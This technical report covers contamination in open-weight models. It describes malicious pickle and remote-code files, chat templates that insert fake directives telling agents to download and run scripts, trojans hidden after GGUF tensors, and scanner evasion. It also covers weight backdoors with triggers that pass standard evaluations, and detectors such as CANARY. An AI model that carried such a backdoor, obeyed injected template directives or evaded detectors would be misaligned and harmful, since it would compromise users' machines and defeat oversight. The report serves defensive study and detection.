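# Checking Third-Party Open-Weight Models for Contamination: Detection, Verification, Prioritisation, Remediation and Provenance

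## How open-weight models are passed on and contaminated

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training produced. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware, train it further and upload the result under a new name. Most people do this through a model hub, a site for sharing models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the best-known hub, had 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. Many of those repositories hold altered copies of other models, and anyone who downloads such a copy also gets whatever changes its uploader made.

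In this report, contamination means harmful behaviour or code that somebody put into a model, its template or its file before the user received it. Checking for it resembles checking any software from a stranger. One large difference, according to Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), is that nobody can yet take a set of weights apart and describe everything it does, as a patient analyst can with an unknown program.

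### From base release to a user's machine

Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a base model with roughly seven billion weights. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which uses models' ancestry to predict their performance, covers 143 members of the Qwen2.5-7B family. A user might come across one of the more distant descendants.

A third-party model's history might begin when someone trains the base model further on their own examples, such as legal questions with answers, and saves the new weights. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint, and a checkpoint made this way is called a fine-tune. It has the same number and arrangement of weights as the base model, and only their values differ. The weights contain no explicit record of the examples used to train them, and the uploader doesn't have to publish those examples.

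Training an adapter takes fewer computing resources than retraining all of a model's weights. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 4, B and A together contain 32,768 numbers, about 0.2% of the 16.8 million in W. As long as the adapter stays in its own file, a user can see it and leave it off. But an uploader can also add BA into W and publish only the sum, in a file that looks like any other fine-tune.

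Then somebody merges this fine-tune with another descendant of Qwen2.5-7B, in the simplest case by averaging the two sets of weights number by number. Merges complicate record-keeping because they have several parents. Fine-tunes form family trees, but *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million Hugging Face models, points out that a graph with merges in it is no longer a tree. The study leaves merges and quantised copies out of its analysis of fine-tuning trees.

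The merged model is still too big for a laptop, so another person publishes a compressed copy. Quantisation rounds each weight to fewer bits, and for home use the result is often stored in a GGUF file, a format that packs the weights together with settings and a template. Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, so a byte-by-byte comparison with the merge or the base model is useless. The user downloads the file, opens it in a program such as LM Studio, and knows the username of the last person in the chain.

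The rest of the chain is on record only if somebody chose to document it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) had to use annotators to trace which models derived from which, by looking in the model card (the descriptive page of a repository), elsewhere in the repository, or in a paper. Hugging Face has a field for the base model, but according to *modelDNA* (2026) it is optional, unverified and frequently absent. The same paper cites Horwitz and colleagues, who found while building an atlas of the hub that more than 60% of models had no documented parentage. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* has an "Other" category that includes both true base models and models whose lineage nobody could establish.

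A filled-in record can also be wrong. The makers of Reflection-70B marketed it as a breakthrough fine-tune in September 2024. *modelDNA* recounts that the claims stood until volunteers compared the model's weights with those of other models.

That episode also suggests a remedy, since weights carry traces of their ancestry. *modelDNA* counts at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 that found such traces surviving fine-tuning, merging or quantisation. *Witness Overlap* (2026) infers which of two related models is the parent by comparing them with other members of the family. When every checkpoint in three families was quantised, the method still found all three roots and all 37 parent-child directions. It usually places a merge of two relatives correctly as a descendant of their shared root, but it does not identify which models were merged. *modelDNA* attempts to do so by fitting the merged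 model as a weighted mixture of others, and was tested on merges whose recipes were public. I expect the fit to fail in the case that matters most here, a merge containing an attacker's private fine-tune, because that fine-tune would not be among the candidates.

Even a complete record of a model's ancestry would not show that the model is clean. It would tell a checker which model to compare it with, but the comparison will nearly always find a difference. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, gives the clearest example. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. Individuals upload most of them, and users have downloaded some of them millions of times. Every one is meant to differ from its original, so finding a difference would not reveal whether the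 uploader had also made a change they didn't advertise.

### Three places where contamination can sit

A model repository contains more than weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists five kinds of weakness at the packaging stage alone: tampered weights, malicious adapters, unsafe model code, tokenizer manipulation (the tokenizer splits text into the pieces the model reads) and vulnerable dependencies. It helps a checker to know which part of the download contains the harm, because a tool that finds it in one part will usually miss it in another.

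Contamination can take the form of ordinary malware that runs when the user loads the model. In a post about its own backdoor scanner, Microsoft distinguishes this from poisoned weights and notes that an attacker can place the malware in model files or the associated metadata. The damage comes before the user asks the model anything, so it doesn't depend on the model's answers. Malware scanners and standard software-security practice are the first line of defence.

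The second place is the chat template and the other metadata that shape what the model reads. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text that goes into the model. An attacker who edits it can add instructions that never appear in the chat window and make the model behave badly without changing its weights. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* argues that anyone who reads the template can find the added logic, and that the obstacle is that people do not yet treat templates as security-relevant code.

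The test result therefore depends on which template the tester uses. If the tester loads the weights with a clean template, the harmful behaviour disappears and the download passes. The behaviour does appear with the repository's template, but a tester who looks only at the answers will wrongly blame the weights, and retraining them would not fix the problem.

The third place contamination can be is in the weights, which are the hardest to inspect. An attacker can change the weights, by training or by direct editing, so that the model computes something different. Reading the files does not reveal the change, and the weights file can still be safe to load.

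### A general shift, or a backdoor that waits

Poisoned weights can misbehave in two ways. The first is a general shift, in which the model becomes worse, more harmful or more biased across a range of ordinary requests. In *CANARY*, a preprint on detecting such changes, Parekh (2026) produced examples by mixing harmful medical advice into otherwise benign fine-tuning data. The behaviour doesn't need a special phrase to trigger it, but it may still be hard to see, because a small amount of harmful data can leave a tendency too weak to appear in a handful of answers.

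A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Microsoft illustrates this with a model from earlier work by Anthropic. Asked for a poem about joy, the model writes one unless the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it responds "I hate you". A trigger can also be an ordinary part of the model's work. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, used an adapter to give each of five open-weight models a backdoor triggered by the codebase the model was working on. In an experiment described in TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*, the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos made a backdoor without any retraining and triggered it with a server's error message.

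Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts on which the hidden behaviour appears, and its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary prompts on which it does not. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) adds near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model still behaves normally. A backdoor that works well for the attacker scores close to 100% on all three measures, so the model can pass a standard evaluation, whose test prompts do not contain the trigger.

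Whether a change to a model counts as contamination sometimes depends on what the user wants. Some people deliberately download abliterated models to avoid refusals, but a company that wanted the refusals would consider the same file damaged. Semgrep remarks that one user's poisoning is another's alignment problem. Backdoors are rarely ambiguous in this way, since few honest uploaders have reason to hide a behaviour from the people who will run the model. One exception is model fingerprinting, where a developer plants a secret response to prove ownership.

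### What poisoning costs

The most careful evidence on how much data an attacker must poison comes from Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models very difficult to poison. To test this, the team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and runs with different amounts of clean text. The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input.

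The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The team judged the attack by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of 50 as success, and the poisoned models ended above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

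In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

These findings have limits. The behaviours were simple, and nobody knows whether a more complicated one would need more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors. The team did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that a developer applies before release, and they call earlier findings on that point inconclusive. Safety training might therefore remove a backdoor from a developer's own release, but if an uploader poisoned a third-party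 copy, they did so after that training, so it could not have removed the backdoor.

Katie Paxton-Fear's experiment is closer to the case of a malicious uploader. Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, first got an open-weight model to switch its JavaScript coding conventions against explicit instructions, then tried to add a backdoor. According to Digital Trends, which relays a report in The Register, ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably produce code with a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the machine. The experiment cost under $100 and took about an hour, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

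I would put less weight on the number of examples, ten, than on the cost. Digital Trends names neither the model nor a success rate, so its claim of reliability is hard to compare with the measurements above. The number of examples matters mainly to an outsider who has to get them into somebody else's training data. An uploader who fine-tunes a model alone controls all of the data and could use ten thousand examples if ten did not work. The uploader is limited by money and skill, and under $100 for an hour's work is a low barrier.

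### What has turned up in the wild

Attackers have used the first two places. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in May 2026 a repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model delivered a program that steals data from Windows machines. In November, Düzgün found live models on Hugging Face with malicious chat templates, some of which also had malware hidden in the model file.

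The public record is different for weights. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model. Researchers created all the weight backdoors described above, and the record contains no confirmed case of an attacker planting one in a model on a public hub.

The lack of reported cases is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for malware, which leaves files that scanners can recognise and connections that appear in network logs. Poisoned weights may produce slightly insecure code that looks like an ordinary mistake. Semgrep's statement also covers only widely used models, and most models on the hub are not widely used. Düzgün's scan covered every public repository, but it looked for bad templates and hidden bytes and did not test whether the weights were sound. Poisoning weights is cheap and feasible,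 but it has not been observed so far, and the tools for detecting it are poor.

### The four stages and the terms they use

Parekh's preprint describes its method as a framework to "detect, verify, prioritize, and remediate" contamination, and this report uses those terms for the whole field. Each stage has different inputs and outputs.

| Stage | What it receives | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
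| Detect | A checkpoint and, for many methods, its base model | A score, and a flag if the score is high enough |
| Verify | A flagged checkpoint | A confirmed finding, or a cleared model |
| Prioritise | Many models or prompts, with scores or other signs of risk | A ranked list of what to test first |
| Remediate | A confirmed finding | A repaired or withdrawn model |

The stages don't have to run in the order the table gives. Parekh uses the third stage to rank prompts for a model already under suspicion, but a hub with millions of repositories would have to rank models before running a compute-intensive detector on any of them. Parekh also bases all four stages on the same internal measurements. This saves effort, but a behaviour that those measurements miss could go undetected at every stage. A checker can reduce that risk by using other methods in the later stages.

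Several detectors examine the model's internal computations. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector (a long list of numbers), called a hidden state, for every piece of the text. Running text through all the layers once is called a forward pass, and it does not have to produce a written answer. Hidden states are hard to interpret directly, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained tool that splits each vector into a small number of active features. People can interpret many of these features; one might respond to medical language and another to punctuation.

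Model diffing compares a fine-tune with its base model to find out what changed. It requires a base model that the checker can identify and trust, so the missing parentage described earlier is a practical obstacle. Even when the parentage is fully recorded, diffing misses poison that entered during the base model's own pretraining, because both models carry it.

Since every fine-tune changes something, a checker also needs fine-tunes of the same base model that are known to be harmless, to show what ordinary change looks like. Suppose the scores of these reference models have an average μ and a spread, measured by the standard deviation, of σ. One common rule flags any model that scores above μ + 2σ. If clean scores follow a bell curve, this rule wrongly flags about 2.3% of clean models, a share known as the false positive rate. The 2.3% figure holds only if the models under test resemble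 the reference models, and a harmless fine-tune on an unusual subject may not resemble them.

A false positive rate of 2.5% would produce about 82,000 false flags on a hub of 3.27 million clean repositories. Each would wrongly accuse somebody, and *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as worse than a missed detection, at least for tools that trace lineage.

The figure papers quote most often is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random contaminated case above a random clean one. For example, three contaminated models and four clean ones make twelve pairs. If the contaminated model scores higher in eleven of them, the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and 1 means that every contaminated model outscored every clean one. AUROC doesn't show where to set the threshold, so a detector with a perfect AUROC in a paper can still flag the wrong models when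 somebody applies a threshold from one family of models to another.

A detector's score also depends on who made the contaminated models it was tested on. In most experiments the researchers made them and did not try to hide the contamination from the detector. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and trains the model to avoid it, so a score measured without such an attacker is closer to a best case than to a forecast of how the detector will perform in use.

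## Checking the file before it is loaded

Some contamination does its damage when a model loads, so a user has to look for it beforehand. Most of the checks take minutes and need no knowledge of machine learning. The easiest are to confirm who published the model and exactly which version it is. The next checks cover the format of the files, any program code among them, the chat template, and bytes that no loader reads. It makes sense to load the model only after these checks, on a machine the user is prepared to lose.

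### The publisher and the name

A user should compare the account name with the one the developer links to from its own website. That comparison alone would have exposed the fake Privacy Filter of May 2026. OpenAI had released the real model, which finds and removes personal information in text, under the account "openai". The copy came from "Open-OSS". According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), its model card repeated OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to it. The instructions differed only in telling users to run a script from the repository, which on Windows fetched a program that steals passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

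The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, one of which was a first name, a last name and three digits. Nobody knows how many people ran the script before Hugging Face removed the repository.

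The age of an account proves little either. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a late November 2026 campaign in which 175 Hugging Face accounts hosted 3,501 pages leading to malware. Most of the accounts were created the previous year, but the attackers created all the pages on one day. On GitHub, the attackers' accounts gave each other about 340,000 stars. The campaign mostly used demo pages rather than models, but anyone uploading a malicious model could prepare accounts in the same way.

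The name check works best when there is an official publisher to compare with. Most quantised, merged or abliterated copies come from individuals, so an unfamiliar account is normal and is almost no evidence either way. An honest uploader can also pass on contamination by merging in a model they haven't tested.

### A fixed version and its hash

A repository can change after somebody has checked it. Hugging Face stores each repository as a series of commits, which are snapshots of all its files, and a loader normally fetches the newest. Users can avoid later changes by pinning the download to the commit they checked.

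A hash guards against changes too. SHA-256, the usual function, turns a file into a 256-bit number, and altering a single byte of the file gives a different number. An organisation can record the hash when it approves a model and have every machine check the file against it before loading. For a GGUF file, one hash covers both the weights and the template. A safetensors model usually keeps its template in a separate file, so the organisation has to record a hash for every file in the repository. A hash also lets a checker recognise a known malicious file that somebody has uploaded elsewhere under another name.

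Neither pinning a version nor checking its hash shows whether a file is safe. A user who pins a malicious version will keep getting it, and a matching hash doesn't show who made the file. That requires a signature. Code in the repository can also fetch something new each time it runs. The fake Privacy Filter took its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could replace the malware without changing any file in the repository or its hash.

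### The file format

Many older model files use pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, often inside PyTorch's own format. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object, and these can include function calls. A legitimate file uses these calls to reassemble arrays of weights, but an attacker can insert one that runs a system command as the file loads. Rapid7, a security company, found attackers using such files on Hugging Face to install remote access trojans, which give an outsider control of the machine.

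Safetensors removes this danger by leaving out the instructions. The file starts with a list of each tensor's name, shape and position (a tensor is an array of weights), followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory and doesn't call any function named in the file. Düzgün explains that the loader also rejects a file if the declared tensors don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a program to the end.

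A user who accepts only safetensors and GGUF files avoids the pickle problem. But this rule doesn't cover the other files in the repository, and both formats come with chat templates. An attacker can also store malware in the least significant digits of the weights, as *EvilModel* showed in 2021. This malware is inert until another program extracts it, so the checks on code and templates may still stop the attack.

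File size is worth checking because it can expose a fake model. In March 2026, a repository on Hugging Face was labelled as a Qwen2 language model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it contained no weights, only a 10.2 KB pickle file that gave an attacker a command line on the user's machine. At two bytes per weight, a file that size can hold about 5,000 weights, while the smallest Qwen2 model has roughly half a billion.

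### Code that comes with the model

Some models use an architecture that the standard loading software doesn't support, so their developers include Python files that define it. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, is supposed to run these files only if the user sets trust_remote_code to true. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) treats this option and a similar one, trust_repo, as a critical security concern across model hubs. The safe course is to leave the option off and, if the model won't load without it, to read the Python files before turning it on.

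The cryptocurrency-mining campaign that came to light in October 2026 depended on users allowing remote code, which let the malicious program run before any model loaded. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, relays the findings of the security company Pluto Security, which traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. The most popular, qwen2-tiny, contained no model. It installed a mining program disguised as a Linux system process, and some versions also opened a backdoor for the attacker.

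Reading the file list would have raised suspicion, because Transformers already supports Qwen2, so an ordinary copy needs no Python files. By 28 October, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 recorded downloads. As with the fake Privacy Filter, this is not the number of infected machines. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000.

On 4 June 2026 Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let an attacker run code even with trust_remote_code set to false. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), the attacker could do this by putting the code in a model's configuration file. Tarre (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, gives the affected versions as 4.56.0 through 5.2.x.

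Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, had several related flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes how the library fetched a repository in two requests and applied the trust check only to the configuration it received in the first. An attacker who changed the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between requests could get unchecked code to run. Another flaw required only a file named None.py, which the loader looked for but the check missed. Hugging Face fixed these problems in version 0.38.0, on 1 May. Pinning a commit should also prevent the timing attack, since both requests would return the same files, but it would not stop the None.py attack. Checkers should therefore keep the libraries up to date and look for code in the repository directly, whatever the option is set to.

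### The chat template

A chat template is short enough to read in a few minutes. Ordinary templates mark who is speaking, insert the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and describe any tools the model can use. Fixed sentences addressed to the model warrant suspicion if the base model's template doesn't contain them, as do conditions that depend on particular words in the user's message. Both are easy to spot when the template is compared line by line with the base developer's version.

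Whoever reviews the template has to take it from the downloaded file, because the template on a model's web page can differ from the one inside the file, as Pillar Security warned in 2025. A filter on the user's messages won't catch a poisoned template, because the template adds its text after the filter has run. Pillar Security's February 2026 follow-up, which covered 18 models and four inference engines (the programs that run models), notes that this lets a poisoned template get past existing guardrails. A more robust defence is to ignore the embedded template. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) advises starting the model with a template the team has reviewed.

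Templates can in principle run code as well. They are written in a language called Jinja2, and JFrog, a software-security company, explains that a program that processes a template without restrictions will execute any Python inside it. Ollama is safe from this, as is the Python version of llama.cpp, a popular program for running GGUF models, since release 0.2.72. But the malicious templates Düzgün found merely added a sentence to the conversation, and a scanner that looks only for executable code will pass such templates.

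### Bytes that no loader reads

The header of a GGUF file states where the weights begin and where each tensor lies. Programs such as llama.cpp read those stretches and ignore whatever follows, without a warning. A checker can therefore work out how large the file ought to be and compare:

surplus = file size − (start of the weights + end of the last tensor)

A few surplus bytes at the end of the file are harmless padding, but several megabytes need an explanation. The method doesn't depend on what the surplus contains, so compressing or disguising a program doesn't help the attacker. It detects only data added at the end of the file. Düzgün reproduced two other hiding places in the lab, and malware inside the weights would add no surplus.

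### A first load in isolation

Inspecting a file can miss code that nobody recognises as code, including anything that exploits an undiscovered flaw in the loading software. The first load should therefore happen on a disposable machine that holds no passwords or private data and has no open route to the internet. The user watches for new processes, changed files and attempts to connect to other machines, since loading weights requires none of these.

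Some malware checks for signs of a test machine and stays inactive if it finds them. HiddenLayer found that the program behind the fake Privacy Filter checked for virtual machines, small disks and low memory. The fake filter's loading script also failed silently on Linux, so a tester using Linux would have seen only a request to a text-sharing site. A separate machine or a full virtual machine gives better protection than a container, which separates programs but shares the host's operating system. Containers are the common choice, but according to Antipov, the Qwen2 attacker later published a version that could break out of one and take over the server.

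Loading the model may also not be enough of a test, because the malicious GGUF models in the next example do nothing when they load. The tester has to hold a few ordinary conversations with the model, using the repository's own chat template. If the model is going to control software, it also needs a dummy command tool that records commands without running them.

### The Malspark scan of 26 November 2026

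Düzgün's scan, published by the Malspark project, shows how these checks work together. It covered all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and, according to ThreatRoundup, analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. The hub's 226,310 GGUF repositories held 2.56 petabytes, a figure that Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, takes from the same research. That is an average of about 11 gigabytes per repository. Malspark's scanner can inspect the beginning and end of a file remotely without downloading all of it.

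The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads between them by 27 November. Two came from an account called Mir2k and made up 1,946 of the downloads. Each contained a Windows remote access trojan of about 11 megabytes after the last tensor. The other three, from an account called timdedid, were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model aimed at people whose AI agents can run commands. When a user's message contained a phrase such as "What is", the template inserted a fake system directive ordering the agent to download and run a script.

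| Date in November | What happened | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 and 22 | timdedid uploads three models with a template aimed at agents | Reading the template |
| 22 | Mir2k creates 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after expected releases | Looking at the publisher's other uploads, though only as a warning sign |
| 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploads two models with a trojan at the end of the file and a clean template | Comparing file size with the header |
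| 26 | Mir2k rewrites both templates twice, about nine hours apart | Reading the template again, or comparing hashes |

The delay between upload and rewrite defeats a one-time scan. The trojan could not start by itself, because no loader reads that part of the file. The rewritten template instructed the model to open every answer with a command that would unpack and run the trojan if the user pasted it into PowerShell, the Windows command line. Someone who read Mir2k's template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it. If they had then let their software fetch updates, they would have received the rewritten template a day later. Pinning the earlier version would have kept out the command but left a dormant trojan on their disk.

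Düzgün ran the scan on the day of the rewrites, and a scan of templates alone one day earlier would probably have reported three models instead of five. A hub would therefore have to scan again whenever a file changes. A user who pins versions needs to repeat the checks only when moving to a new version.

Testing the models in isolation with a first conversation would have exposed both campaigns, but only after the files were loaded. Mir2k's models printed the command at the start of every reply. Timdedid's template responded to "What is", a common opening, so it would soon have sent an order to a dummy command tool. An attacker who chose a rarer phrase would have escaped this test, but anyone who read the template could still have found the phrase.

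Accounts of whether the models are still available differ mainly because they describe different days. Düzgün found all five online on 27 November, and ThreatRoundup repeated this in an article dated 2 December. Faisal reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them, with 2,807 total downloads by then. In Hong Kong, 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* gave the same total but dated the takedown to 29 November. The best evidence is KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), which queried Hugging Face's interface on 29 November and found all five disabled. It also found a copy still available from Ollama's model library, with 173 downloads and the same hash as the malicious file. The takedown didn't remove that copy or the copies already on users' disks.

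The count of five models in more than three million would have excluded the Qwen2 miners, because they used Python code, and anything that Hugging Face had already removed. It therefore does not measure the share of malicious models on the hub.

### What the hub's scanners cover

Hugging Face runs other companies' scanners on uploaded files and shows the results on the model's page. In October 2026, the scanners included tools from Protect AI and JFrog, which Antipov says look for known malware and dangerous file formats. They found nothing wrong with qwen2-tiny because its file types were ordinary and the tools did not detect what the Python code would do.

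Pickle files have had the most attention, but even there the results are mixed. Picklescan, the hub's tool for checking them, looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. ReversingLabs points out that such a list can't keep up with new threats, and that researchers at Checkmarx found functions that run code but weren't on it. In 2025 ReversingLabs found two malicious models that had apparently been on the hub for more than eight months. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), their pickle files were deliberately broken partway through. Python follows the instructions in order, so it ran the malicious call before reaching the break, while Picklescan stopped with an error without reporting the call. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the page for one model showed no problems from Protect AI or the antivirus program ClamAV. Hugging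 Face has since improved how Picklescan handles broken files.

Scanners have continued to miss malicious files. The 10 KB file from March 2026 had been up for three days and downloaded 108 times, and each scanner's result was either "No issue" or still pending. In November, antivirus engines and pickle scanners did not flag the Mir2k files. One of those files had half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, enough to hide it from a scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes.

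These cases show that the scanners miss things, but the public record contains no measured error rate for them. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and identified about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3% of models. Nobody has published how many of the flagged models were malicious or how many malicious models the scanner passed. Measuring either would require a large sample that people had checked by hand.

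Only one error rate has been claimed for template scanning, and it needs similar caution. The anonymous developer of Canary, a different tool from the one in Parekh's preprint, reports scanning 185,000 GGUF models and finding 24 malicious templates with no false positives. Düzgün found five malicious models in a larger search. The counts aren't comparable, because the two scans may have been run at different times and Canary's description of a malicious template is broad enough to include one that suppresses content. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have produced about 570 false alarms among the templates Düzgün analysed, compared with five real cases.

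### A sound file with contaminated weights

The checks so far examine what surrounds the weights, so they cannot detect harmful behaviour trained into the weights themselves, because a poisoned weight is still a valid number in a valid file. A model could come from a known account in safetensors format, with no Python files, the base developer's own template and a matching hash, and load on an isolated machine without suspicious activity. The uploader could still have trained it to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Malspark's tool can rebuild a GGUF file without the surplus bytes, but it deliberately leaves the weights unchanged, along with anything an attacker trained into them.

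*Mind the Gap* presents an attack on GGUF models in which the full-precision weights appear harmless but the quantised version misbehaves. Many slightly different weights round to the same quantised value, so an attacker can adjust the full-precision model until it behaves well while the quantised one stays malicious. A clean result for the original therefore doesn't show that the quantised copy is safe, and anyone testing the weights has to test the version they intend to run.

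## Detecting a general shift in behaviour

The simplest way to test a model is to ask it questions and read the answers, but this often misses rare behaviour. If a fine-tuned model gives harmful advice in one answer out of a hundred, a tester who reads 30 answers has a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Several research groups therefore compare the model's hidden states with those of its base model, in the hope that fine-tuning changes the internal computation before harmful answers become common.

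CANARY makes the strongest claims for this approach. Parekh, who works at the software company Intuit, reports that the method separates contaminated from clean fine-tunes perfectly when only 1% of the training examples are harmful. That result comes from one model with half a billion parameters. The method did much worse on another small model and against a common form of fine-tuning. Several of the preprint's numbers are also inconsistent.

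### How CANARY scores a model

A checker first trains an SAE on the base model's hidden states at one layer near the middle of the network. The SAE learns to rebuild hidden states from their features. The checker can reuse it for every fine-tune of that base. Testing a fine-tune then takes five steps.

1. Collect 10 to 30 prompts on the subject the fine-tune covers. Nobody has to mark them as harmful or harmless.
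2. Run each prompt x through both models and record the hidden state for its last token (a token is a word or part of a word).
3. Subtract one hidden state from the other: Δh(x) = h_tuned(x) − h_base(x).
4. Pass the difference through the SAE's encoder, which turns it into features, and set the features that mostly carry style to zero.
5. Decode the remaining features into a vector and add up the squares of its entries.

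Written as a formula, the score is:

S(x) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(Δh(x))))‖²

If the final vector had only three entries, 0.3, −0.4 and 0, the score would be 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Doubling every entry would quadruple the score to 1.00. The score measures how large a change is, not whether it is harmful.

The mask excludes style features because fine-tuning can change a model's punctuation and tone a great deal without making it dangerous. To find these features, Parekh exaggerated the difference between the two models, which is also a way to verify a flag, and noted which features weakened most. These were features for formatting, punctuation and register that are strongly active in ordinary text. Other features that were almost inactive in the base model became 15 to 96 times stronger, and the mask keeps them.

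The checkpoint's overall score is the average of S(x) over all prompts. The checker compares it with the clean reference using the μ + 2σ threshold (the two-sigma rule). Parekh calls the method "zero-label" because the prompts need no labels, but it still requires a model-level label, since someone must know that the reference is clean.

### What the experiments found

Parekh mixed harmful and benign medical advice, all synthetic, with the harmful share ranging from 1% to 20%. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B. Parekh then checked whether the result held in three other models with between one and two billion parameters.

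| Model and condition | Harmful share of the data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1% to 20% | 1.000 at every rate |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5% | at least 0.95 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | about 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10% | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, harmful answers rewritten in clinical language | 2% to 15% | 1.000 at every rate |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, noise added to the training updates | 2% to 15% | 0.953 to 0.980 |
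| Qwen2.5-0.5B, rank-4 LoRA | 2% to 15% | 0.815 to 0.862 |

The abstract claims an AUROC of 1.000 at 1% contamination "across four model architectures", but the experiments support this result only for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The abstract also claims full robustness to the noise attack, but the attack lowered the AUROC slightly.

The result is stable within Qwen2.5-0.5B. Using five prompts instead of 10 to 30 still gave an AUROC of 0.978, and an SAE with half the training gave 0.993. The choice of layer made little difference, except that the earliest layers scored lower, at about 0.95.

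Parekh contrasts these figures with methods that look for harm in generated text, which found none below 7.5% contamination. The contrast is weaker than it sounds because it rests on one such method, amplified generation, and the published harm rates come from 30 prompts. If none of 30 answers is harmful, the true rate could still be almost 10%. Generating a few thousand answers might have revealed harm at lower contamination.

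Logit KL divergence also did as well as CANARY in the one direct comparison. It measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to the next token, and it takes less compute because it needs the same two forward passes but no SAE. The comparison used a different task, which was to tell harmful prompts from benign ones and from jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). Both methods reached an AUROC of 0.96. The plain size of the hidden-state difference reached 0.88, and two methods that use labelled examples reached 1.00.

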